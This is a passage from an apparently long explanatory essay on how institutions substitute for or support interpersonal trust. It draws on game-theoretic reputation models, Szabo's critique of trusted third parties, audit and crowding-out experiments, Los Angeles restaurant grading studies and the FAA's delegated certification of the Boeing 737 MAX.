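The model contains two games. In the trust game, a "chooser" decides whether to trust an "actor". If the chooser trusts, he loses k and the actor gains r. The actor can then deal honestly, which means he gives up c₁ and the chooser gains a benefit b that is larger than k, or he can cheat and keep all of r. Each chooser plays once and leaves, while actors stay and build reputations. With probability p₁, later choosers see how an actor behaved in his last trust game.

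Actors differ only in their patience, measured by the discount factor δ from the previous section. In each round, an actor plays the trust game with probability q. If choosers distrust everyone without a visible record, which is the most favourable case for honesty, honest dealing pays for an actor when

δ ≥ c₁ / (p₁ × q × r).

Lie-Panis and colleagues call the right-hand side the difficulty of cooperation. In their numerical example, p₁ is 0.25, q is 0.5 and r is 2, so a good reputation is worth at most 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 in the next round. If a player gives up 0.5 by being honest, the difficulty is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Discount factors are always below 1, so none can reach 2, and everybody cheats and choosers stop trusting anyone.

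Actors who don't play the trust game in a given round play the institution game instead. Here they decide whether to pay c₂ towards an institution that polices other people's trust games. They get nothing for this except a reputation, and choosers see what they did with probability p₂. The institution spends the money on rewards for honest dealing (β), on penalties for cheating (γ) and on monitoring that raises the chance of observation by π. Its budget for each trust game is

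β + γ + c₁ × π = ρ × c₂ × (1 − q) × n₂ / (q × n).

On the right, n₂ is the number of the n actors who are willing to contribute, and ρ is the institution's efficiency, the amount of incentive it produces from each unit it receives. On the left, c₁ converts extra observation into the same units as the money.

The model assumes that contributing costs less than honest dealing and is easier to observe, even after the institution has made honest dealing less costly and more visible (c₂ ≤ c₁ − β − γ and p₂ ≥ p₁ + π). In the numerical example, contributing costs a third as much as honest dealing does without the institution, and choosers observe contributing with probability 0.75, compared with 0.25 for honest dealing without the institution. The institution offers no rewards and divides its budget equally between penalties and monitoring.

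Suppose again that honest dealing costs 0.5, and that four in five actors are willing to contribute. With an efficiency of 3, the institution has 3 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.4 to spend on each trust game. Half of this pays for a penalty of 0.2, and the other half raises the chance of observation by 0.4. The table compares this case with an efficiency of 1/3 and with no institution.

| | No institution | Efficiency 1/3 | Efficiency 3 |
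|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that choosers see how an actor dealt | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Cost of honesty, less the penalty for cheating | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Discount factor needed for honesty | 2.00 (impossible) | 1.64 (impossible) | 0.51 |

With the efficient institution, an actor will be honest if he values next round's income at about half its face value or more. He will contribute even if he values it at only about a quarter. Every actor patient enough to be honest therefore also contributes, so choosers have good reason to distrust anyone who refuses.

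Lie-Panis and colleagues solved the model for many levels of patience and difficulty. Without an institution, cooperation falls quickly as difficulty rises and becomes impossible at a difficulty of 1. An institution with an efficiency of 1/3 makes little difference. One with an efficiency of 3 can sustain cooperation at difficulties above 1, and above 3 in some populations with high patience. Where people would have cooperated anyway, the institution lowers average payoffs by up to 1 percent.

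This answers the regress, because the chain of guardians can stop at the first one that ordinary reputation can keep honest. Lie-Panis applies the idea to aviation, where supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check supervisors, national authorities audit airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. At each step there are fewer people to watch, and more of what they do is visible. The chain ends with the public, so the people the institution protects also have to guard it.

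### When the reply fails

The forest detectives were easier to watch than the villagers, but many guardians are harder to watch than the people they check. A diner can taste a bad meal, but she can't tell whether the inspector looked in the refrigerator. Shapiro's auditors and bond raters do expert work in private, and people may discover their mistakes only years later. The model's central assumption is false in such cases, and another layer of checking could make the problem harder.

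The institution also has to be efficient, and enough people have to care about their future reputation. An official has little reason to protect his good name if he plans to retire next month or if a bribe is worth more to him than his career. Contributing must also be a good enough sign of honesty, because some actors are patient enough to contribute but still cheat in the trust game. In the example above, a chooser gives up 0.5 when she trusts and receives 1 if she is treated honestly, so she should trust contributors only if at least half of them are honest.

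A more serious limitation is that nobody in the model can corrupt the institution. Actors either contribute or don't, and the money turns into penalties and monitoring at a fixed rate. Shapiro worried about people who subvert the institution for personal gain, a case that Lie-Panis and colleagues leave for later research. The detectives in their example could take bribes, but the model doesn't represent them. The model therefore shows that a regress can end, provided that honest participation in the institution is visible and requires little sacrifice. Whether a particular regulator or auditor meets those conditions is an empirical question.

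*Professionals of trust*, by Lie-Panis, André and Miton, also gives a formal reply to the problem of concentration. It compares sellers who deal directly with buyers to sellers who go through an intermediary, such as fishers who supply a seafood shop. If 1,000 fishers sell through 250 shops, each shop handles four times as many sales as a fisher would alone, so it has four times as much business to lose from a bad fish. In the paper's example, each fisher's catch has one buyer per period, and a higher discount rate means less patience. Fishers are honest at discount rates of up to 3, while shops check their fish at rates of up to 12. Trade can then survive among people too impatient to deal honestly with each other directly.

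However, having more to lose only helps with failures the firm can prevent, not with a flood that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. The model also leaves out market power. Real intermediaries can sometimes raise their fees, shut out sellers or manipulate what buyers hear, which the model's shops can't do. A firm whose customers have nowhere else to go may also keep them after a scandal.

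### Removing the intermediary

If every guardian needs a guardian, one response is to design systems that don't need any. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, argued for this in computer security. Engineers often solve a difficult problem on paper by assuming a "trusted third party" who will behave well. Szabo argued that this assumption only shows where the system is weak. He favoured replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" to make the weakness obvious.

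Szabo's main example was the certificate authority. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading what a customer sends to her bank's website, but it can't show whether the site belongs to the bank. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for this. Szabo had helped to build one and found that the authority was by far the most expensive part of the system. The encryption software cost each user a few dollars, while Verisign, the leading authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate. Its identity checks were also much more vulnerable to failure than the encryption. Free certificates have since become common, but browsers still depend on the authorities that issue them.

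Szabo thought it was sometimes better to accept a small security gap than to pay someone to close it. The designers of SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, did without certificate authorities, even though an attacker could in principle impersonate the other computer the first time a user connected. Szabo knew of no case of anyone using this gap to spy on an SSH user.

He also recommended dividing trust among several parties. In a mix network, a message passes through a chain of relays, and the sender's privacy is safe if even one of them is honest. If each of five relays is dishonest with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all five are dishonest only once in 100,000 times. But the message gets through only if every relay works. If each one breaks down with probability 0.1, the message is lost 41 percent of the time and the sender has to try again. And if all five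 run the same software, one flaw in it could expose the sender.

Bitcoin does something similar for money. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in 2008 as a system "based on cryptographic proof instead of trust", a phrase quoted in *Trust in blockchain-based systems*. Many computers, rather than a bank, hold copies of a shared ledger, called a blockchain, and check each new payment against the same rules. A computer must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation before it can add a group of payments. Anyone trying to rewrite an old payment would have to redo that work faster than everyone else could extend the ledger.

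People often call systems like Bitcoin "trustless", but Szabo wrote in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, "There is no such thing as a fully trustless institution or technology." Even in the strongest of these systems, he noted, a group with well under 100 percent of the computing power can cheat the rest. When Bitcoin was eight years old, he estimated that its puzzle-solving machines used more than 500 megawatts of electricity. He thought this was justified because it let strangers across the world use the same money without trusting a bookkeeper.

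Users also depend on the software. Singer and Bishop (2020) argue in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful* that checking a component spreads reliance over the component, the check and the people who run the check, rather than removing it. For example, computers once accepted connections based on network addresses, which an attacker could fake. Cryptography made faking them harder, but users then had to rely on the keys and whoever managed them.

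An attack by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that reading the code is not a complete defence either. A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him in. He then made it insert both changes whenever it translated a new copy of the compiler, and restored the compiler's original source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and using the altered compiler to translate the clean source would produce another corrupt compiler.

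Someone who holds bitcoin is in much the same position. She doesn't need to trust a bank, but very few users have read the ledger software, and fewer still could say whether the compiler and computer chips it depends on are sound. In practice she trusts the programmers who maintain the code and the volunteers who inspect their changes. Like the forest detectives, these people are few and do much of their work in public, but Thompson's attack left no trace in the public part of the work.

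Removing an intermediary can still be useful. Szabo accepted that every security system relies on somebody, and claimed only that designers can often replace a large and costly intermediary with a smaller one and some mathematics. One of his examples was a secure circuit board that lets users verify which program a distant server is running. The server's operator can no longer secretly swap in a different program, though users still have to trust the company that made the board.

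## The view that institutions still depend on trustworthy members

Nobody watched the forest detectives in Lie-Panis's example all day. In every institution, people do some work that the rules don't fully specify and nobody monitors. On one common view, institutions can't function unless most of these people do that work well anyway.

Trade unions have long taken advantage of how incomplete rules are. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what their contracts and manuals require. The work slows or stops, which wouldn't happen if the manuals covered everything that needs doing.

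Heavier penalties can't always make up for missing supervision. Suppose a mechanic saves $50 worth of effort by skipping a check, and his employer finds out with probability p. A fine deters him only if it is at least $50 / p. If the employer discovers one skipped check in ten, $500 is enough. If the employer discovers one in 10,000, the fine has to be $500,000, which he couldn't pay.

The chance of discovery often depends on other employees. Suppose the fine is $100 and three colleagues see him skip the check. If each would report him with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The expected fine is $87.50, so he does the check. If each would report him with probability 0.1, the expected fine is only $27.10, and he skips it. The rule and the fine are the same in both cases, but they work only when enough of the employer's staff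 are conscientious. Shapiro's guardians, such as auditors and regulators, need honest staff for the same reason.

### What outsiders can know about an institution

If an institution depends on its members, people who want to trust it need to know something about them. The political theorist Russell Hardin doubted that citizens usually have this knowledge. In *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook summarises his definition of trust as "encapsulated interest". One person trusts another to do a particular thing when she believes that he has a reason to take her interests into account, such as caring about her or wanting to keep the relationship going. She might trust a neighbour to feed her cat but not to drive her car.

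In *Do we want trust in government?* (1999), Hardin separates citizens' trust in one another, which government can support, from their trust in government itself. His definition makes trust in government hard to achieve. To trust a tax office, a citizen would have to know that the officials who handle her file care about her interests, or that their jobs give them good reason to act as if they did. Few citizens know the officials or have studied their duties and incentives. Most can only observe that the office has treated people fairly so far and expect this to continue.

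Relying on such a record is reasonable, as it is with an airline, but the record is less useful when conditions change. If a new government halves the officials' pay, someone who knows only how the office behaved last year can't tell whether its staff will start taking bribes.

According to Cook's summary, Hardin also complained that writers on trust often confuse it with trustworthiness. Persuading citizens to trust a corrupt tax office would only make them easier to cheat, so a reformer should try to improve how officials behave. Governments often try to do this with audits and targets.

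### When audits get in the way

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, based on her BBC Reith Lectures, that such measures can damage the conduct they are supposed to secure. Like Shapiro, she thought that any chain of checks has to end in trust. More distinctively, she claimed that British governments had spent two decades making public services more accountable in ways that made it harder for conscientious people to do their jobs.

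Regulators can't easily measure good teaching or good medicine, so they choose indicators that are easy to count, such as exam passes or the length of a waiting list. They then rank schools and hospitals by these numbers and tie funding to the results. Suppose a hospital with 100 hours of surgery available can do either 100 one-hour minor operations or 20 five-hour major ones. The minor operations shorten the waiting list five times as much, even if the patients who need major surgery are much sicker. O'Neill gave similar examples of schools with reason to choose easier exams and lecturers who publish too early because their department's funding depends on it.

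Audits also take time. O'Neill described police procedures so demanding that officers prepared fewer cases for court, and record-keeping that left doctors less time to listen to patients. Some requirements conflicted. Hospitals had to put emergencies first, but they could expect criticism for postponing routine operations and lacked the capacity to do both. She thought the new systems mainly made professionals answer to regulators and funders, although governments presented them as accountability to the public.

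O'Neill offered examples rather than measurements, so her lectures don't show how much harm the audits did or whether they also prevented any. Professionals have an interest in claiming that outsiders can't judge them, and some need closer supervision than they get. Harold Shipman, whom O'Neill mentions in passing, was a family doctor who murdered patients for years before anyone stopped him. O'Neill also treated growing reports of mistrust as a sign that the reforms had failed, although she argued in the same lectures that such reports are poor evidence. Her reason was that people who told pollsters they distrusted hospital consultants still complained when their operations were delayed.

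Her alternative, "intelligent accountability", would give institutions some freedom to govern themselves and have them explain their work to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess it. Such judges would notice if a hospital was neglecting its sickest patients to shorten a waiting list. But they would have to use their own judgment, so the system would depend on their honesty and competence too. The argument continues in British universities. *The Actual and Potential Impact of Accountability on Academic Professionalism* (2026) describes academics' autonomy there as still contested.

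### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Economists call it "crowding out" when outside controls or rewards make people less inclined to be trustworthy of their own accord. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied how this might happen when courts enforce contracts only some of the time.

In their game, the first player decides whether to offer the second player a contract. If she doesn't, each receives 50 cents. If she does and he keeps it, each receives $1.50. If he breaks it, the contract is enforced with probability p. When it is enforced, he has to compensate her and pay the legal costs, which leaves her with $1.50 and him with $1.20. When it isn't enforced, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

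A second player who cares only about money breaks the contract if

1.20p + 2.50(1 − p) > 1.50,

which is true when p is below about 0.77. A first player who expects him to break it will still offer it if

1.50p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50,

which is true when p is above about 0.23. Between these two values, cheating pays, but so does dealing with a cheat.

Bohnet and colleagues assume that some people are too honest ever to break a contract and that first players can recognise them. They also assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. The table uses the three probabilities from their experiment.

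| Chance of enforcement | First player's average if he cheats | Second player's average if he cheats | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.33 | $2.37 | Only honest people get contracts, and honesty spreads |
| 0.5 | $0.85 | $1.85 | Everyone gets contracts, and honesty dies out |
| 0.9 | $1.37 | $1.33 | Everyone keeps contracts, whether honest or not |

With medium enforcement, the first player has no reason to find out whether her partner is honest, because even a contract with a cheat earns her more than the 50 cents she would get by staying out. Cheats then average $1.85 and honest people $1.50. With weak enforcement she has to be careful, so cheats get no contracts and earn 50 cents.

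The experiment involved 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds. In five of the six sessions, they had a new anonymous partner each round. These groups began with three rounds of weak, medium or strong enforcement, then all played six with weak enforcement. Over those six rounds, the share of contracts that second players kept rose from 41 to 77 percent. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from cheating to honesty, and none switched back.

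The share was highest in the last round, when nobody had future business to protect. In the sixth session, where partners stayed together, all eight pairs completed a contract in the eighth round and none did in the ninth. Reputation can explain that pattern, but not honesty towards a stranger in the final round.

These results support light enforcement less strongly than they first appear to, because many first players avoided the risk by not offering a contract. In the last round, only 34 of 69 first players offered one, and 26 pairs (38 percent of all pairs) completed one. In the group that began with strong enforcement, 12 of 14 pairs (86 percent) completed a contract in each of the first three rounds.

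The evidence that medium enforcement erodes honesty is even weaker. In the two groups that began with it, second players kept 36 percent of their contracts in the first round and 30 percent in the third. Bohnet and colleagues' statistical analysis found that a group's history affected whether people kept contracts. But it scored history by adding a point for each round of weak enforcement and subtracting one for each round of medium enforcement, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by medium enforcement.

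The model's explanation also doesn't quite fit the experiment. First players knew how many contracts the whole group had kept in the previous round, but they couldn't recognise an honest partner. So they couldn't reward honest people with more contracts, which is how honesty spreads in the model. Bohnet and colleagues show that if people know too little about their partners, weak enforcement makes honesty decline instead. The result that weak enforcement helps honesty spread therefore applies better to a firm that screens its applicants for character, or to a lender who knows her borrowers, than to a city of strangers.

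### Control as a sign of distrust

Control may also backfire because people resent it. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* by pairing a principal with an agent. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum or leave him free. A selfish agent would give nothing if he was free, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set the minimum.

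| Minimum the principal could set | Average given by free agents | Average given by controlled agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. As a result, principals who set a minimum of 5 or 10 ended up with less than if they had set none. A minimum of 20 was high enough to outweigh the lost goodwill.

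Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran the versions with the two lower minimums four more times, with 476 participants. Agents again held back when principals controlled them, but usually not by enough to cancel out the gains from control. Some people clearly resent control, but these experiments don't show that it usually leaves a manager worse off.

Field studies suggest that similar problems occur outside the laboratory. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini reported that after several Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, about twice as many parents came late. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy rather than as an imposition on the teachers.

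Strict workplace rules can set loyalty to colleagues against loyalty to the employer. In *Fixing Security Together*, Kirlappos and Sasse (2015) analysed 208 interviews about computer security with employees of two multinational companies. When security rules stopped people from doing their work, they turned to each other for help. An employee locked out of a system might ask to borrow a colleague's password, for example, and the colleague would have to choose between keeping the company's trust and keeping her co-worker's. Kirlappos and Sasse found that helping made employees "partners in crime" and strengthened the bond between them.

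The same habit of helping makes the company easier to attack, because an outsider can pose as a colleague in trouble. Yet many of the employees who broke rules still cared about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a large multinational to describe conscientious staff who made their own security arrangements when they couldn't follow the official ones. For instance, someone who shared a password might change it afterwards. Management can't easily check such improvised measures, and some may be unsafe.

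*Fixing Security Together* shows how a rule can fail even when the people it governs are trying to do the right thing. Kirlappos and Sasse recommend designing security so that employees don't have to choose between protecting the company and helping a colleague. The interviewees were volunteers who answered a notice in a company newsletter, and the study doesn't show how often people broke rules or whether looser rules would have led to fewer breaches.

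### How institutions can help people trust each other

Many social scientists think that good institutions do more to build trust than to erode it. The basic idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a government to keep order before they can safely deal with one another. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *A Theory of Institutions and Trust* (2009) that later theories explain this relationship badly, because the most sophisticated accounts of trust focus on personal relationships and have little room for institutions, while the dominant rational-choice theories of institutions deal only with whether people comply.

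Hardin's definition suggests one way to connect trust in an institution with trust in its members. Suppose a trade association expels members who cheat their suppliers. A supplier then knows that a fellow member has a strong interest in staying on good terms with her. She may trust him with something the rules don't cover, such as the drawings for a new machine.

This works only if the institution leaves people some choice. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell repeats Hardin's example of a woman who holds a gun to a man's head. She can be almost certain that he will do as she says, but she doesn't trust him. Likewise, if the association could detect and punish every form of misconduct, the supplier wouldn't need to form an opinion of her fellow members.

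Safeguards can also make it less risky to find out whether someone is honest. Cook describes an argument by the sociologist Carol Heimer that measures based on distrust, such as insurance, can help trust develop. Suppose a trader gains $100 if a stranger deals with her honestly and loses $1,000 if he cheats. She should deal with him only if the chance that he is honest is above 91 percent. If insurance reduces her loss to $50, a chance of just over one in three is enough. She can then deal with him and learn from how he behaves.

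But people who lose less from a mistake are also less choosy about whom they deal with, which is how medium enforcement harms honesty in Bohnet and colleagues' model. In their game, a first player who gets no compensation for a broken contract ends up 30 cents worse off than if she had stayed out. If insurance cut this loss to 5 cents, she would offer contracts even to known cheats whenever the chance of enforcement was above about 5 percent, instead of 23 percent. Heimer's traders learn to trust because they use their safety to gather information about each other. If they stop paying attention once they are insured, the insurance could have the opposite effect.

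Heimer's main case is an organisation that had to gather this information without help from the law. "Jane" connected women with doctors willing to perform abortions before the US Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling in 1973, when abortion was illegal in much of the country. Neither side could go to court if the other betrayed it, and many unqualified people were offering abortions. Jane's members interviewed women afterwards about how competent and trustworthy the doctors had been. Women who relied on Jane therefore benefited from earlier patients' experience, but the arrangement still required doctors, patients and members to keep each other's secrets.

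Bodoh-Creed, in *Endogenous Institutional Selection, Building Trust, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar case for the state with a mathematical model. In the model, people can trade under contracts enforced by the state, which has limited capacity, or through private arrangements based on trust, which attract some partners who cheat. Better state enforcement increases trust and both kinds of trade. One plausible reason is that untrustworthy people have less to gain from private deals once the courts offer them a good alternative. This result contradicts the simple view that people need less trust when there is more law, but it is theoretical and depends on how people choose between the two systems.

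### Replacing, supporting and eroding trust

An institution can replace trust in individuals where it can specify what they should do, see whether they have done it and punish them if they haven't. Strong enforcement achieved this in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, but only while it lasted. When the group that had kept 12 of 14 contracts in each round moved to weak enforcement, its second players broke seven of the next nine, which shows that they had been reliable without being trustworthy. But by the last round, after six rounds of weak enforcement, they kept eight out of ten.

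Replacing personal trust with institutions may also leave people worse at judging each other. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found in experiments that Japanese participants were less trusting than Americans, and suggested this was because Japanese society provides stronger assurances of good behaviour. Yamagishi also found, as Cook reports, that people who trust others readily are better at predicting who will cooperate, while less trusting people tend to avoid dealing with strangers. Neither finding proves that strong institutions cause the difference, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

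Institutions are more likely to erode trustworthiness when they interfere with good conduct but cannot ensure it. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, a low minimum offended agents and gained the principal little. A waiting-list target can do more damage, because a doctor who ignores it to treat the sickest patients first may cost her hospital money. A heavier penalty would only increase the pressure on her to treat less sick patients first.

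When good work is hard to measure, institutions do better to support people's judgment than to try to replace it. An airline can record how long its pilots sleep between flights, but not every mistake they notice and correct in the cockpit. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system that NASA runs can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. By giving up some penalties, the regulator learns about errors that no inspector would have seen, but only because pilots are honest enough to report them.

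## Do brands, inspections and certificates track what they vouch for?

A diner who picks a restaurant by the grade in its window assumes that cleaner kitchens get better grades and make fewer people ill. Airline passengers make a similar assumption about certified aircraft, as do people who type passwords into websites that their browser marks as secure. Researchers and official investigators have checked such assumptions against what happened in the kitchen, the aircraft or the network.

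### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results, and inspectors began issuing grade cards in January 1998. Each restaurant started with 100 points and lost a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

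Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but diners rarely saw the results until 1998, when restaurants began displaying grade cards. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compares the periods before and after the cards were introduced. Before, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its inspection score. Afterward, where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. An average restaurant with an A gained nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection scores also rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.

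Some of the rise in scores probably came from more lenient inspectors. Scores had been spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards many restaurants got exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Scores were also noisy. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009) shows that before the cards, two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for two restaurants picked at random. Since each letter covers about ten points, many restaurants could have changed grade from one visit to the next.

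In 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie made a fuller comparison and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut admissions by 20 percent. This was their most influential finding. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York and South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading, and its advocates often cited the estimate.

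Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, traced the fall to the waning of a salmonella outbreak. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and collected reports of salmonella going back to 1964. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original study period. The main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its cards, and they fell at least as far in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

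| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had missed. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern California counties, treating them as if they had introduced cards in 1998. Admissions there appeared to fall by roughly a quarter, about the same as when the researchers repeated the calculation for Los Angeles. None of the other counties had changed its grading policy, so the method can't show that the cards caused the fall in Los Angeles.

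Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by the comparison with central and northern California but agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because the decline had begun in 1994 and the supposed effect of the cards appeared across the whole region within the first three months of 1998. Jin and Leslie's original figures make such a fast effect even harder to believe. During those months, restaurants in Los Angeles itself spent about 85 percent of their days without a card because inspectors hadn't reached them yet.

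The outbreak explains the fall in admissions better than the cards do. The cards may still have had a modest health benefit, which would be hard to detect because hospital admissions for these illnesses are rare and vary a lot from year to year. Ho and colleagues also did not challenge the findings about scores and revenue, and diners did respond to the grades, whether or not the grades made them safer.

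Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to inspections. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. As in Los Angeles, though, something else that changed in the city may explain the difference. A study quoted in barfblog's *Make it mandatory* tested inspections more directly by comparing hygiene scores in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with laboratory tests of food from the same businesses. It found that the scores were associated with contamination. A careful inspection can therefore reveal something real about a kitchen, even if the benefit of publishing the result is uncertain.

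### What a chain's name was worth

Before 1998, diners in Los Angeles had to judge hygiene mostly by a restaurant's name and their own experience. Inspectors couldn't fine a dirty restaurant, and they could close one only in extreme cases, such as after two consecutive scores below 60. Yet about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A. In a 2009 study, Jin and Leslie asked whether reputation was the reason.

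They found that chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent restaurants of a similar kind in the same area. Chains with more branches in Los Angeles scored higher still, which fits the idea that a brand protects customers more when the company has more business to lose. The scores also give some support to Schneier's guess that a fast-food chain is probably safer than an expensive restaurant. After the cards were introduced, chains still scored above independents, while restaurants in the Zagat guide, which tend to be expensive, scored slightly below average.

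Many branches of a chain belong to franchisees, who run their own business under the chain's name. This gives them a reason to cut corners. Suppose one branch in a chain of 100 can save $1,000 by cleaning less, but doing so loses $5,000 in business, spread evenly over all the branches. A company that owns every branch would lose $4,000 overall, so it would keep the branch clean. A franchisee who owns only that branch would save $1,000 and lose $50.

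The inspection scores suggest that some franchisees behaved this way. Before the cards, Burger King's franchised restaurants scored 4.89 points lower than those the company owned. After the cards, when diners could see how clean each branch was, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. Burger King was an extreme case. Across all chains, the gap before the cards was only 0.6 points after allowing for other differences between restaurants.

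Not all the evidence fits this explanation. Before the cards, 20 branches passed from company ownership to franchisees, and their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2 when it should have fallen. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner tends to improve a branch at first. Lenient inspectors may also partly explain why the gap narrowed after 1998, since rounding scores up to 90 would make restaurants look more alike even if their kitchens hadn't changed.

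A chain's name was therefore a real but weak sign of cleanliness. The 3.7-point advantage was less than half the average difference between two inspections of the same restaurant.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified as safe in 2017. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the plane level. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

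Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX were relying on the FAA's certificate, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the work behind it. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's staff, who represent the agency while the manufacturer keeps paying them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of this arrangement. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees for some 1,500 Boeing representatives, or one for every 33.

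Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate work too. Under the American system, US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. But as with the delivery firm that might lose a whole load, a long run of safe flights provides little evidence about whether a new design has a rare and catastrophic flaw.

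The representatives' independence was doubtful. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee's staff found several cases in which representatives knew of a safety problem with the MAX and raised it inside Boeing, but didn't tell the FAA because no rule required them to. Penalties were also small compared with Boeing's profits. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA investigations, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred.

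*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An earlier audit, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, had found that FAA inspectors who oversaw manufacturers often picked up minor paperwork errors rather than serious risks. The FAA was partly confirming that others had done the checks, much as Shapiro's credit analysts looked for an insurer's guarantee instead of studying the project.

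People disagree about which reform would have caught the flaw. Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of a plane from 1967, which exempted it from some modern requirements. The House committee's staff thought that treating it as a new aircraft might have exposed the danger. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer.

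The flaw became public only because people died, and even then the FAA acted slowly. It left the MAX in service after the first crash. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and the European Union followed a day later, but the FAA waited until 13 March. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

Congress also passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which among other things gave the FAA a say over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf. These fixes were incomplete. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of recertifying the plane. Airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* describes the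 inspector general's continuing concerns about the FAA's oversight of Boeing's representatives and its shortage of engineers. A later audit, summarised in the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, also found weaknesses in how the agency supervised Boeing's factories.

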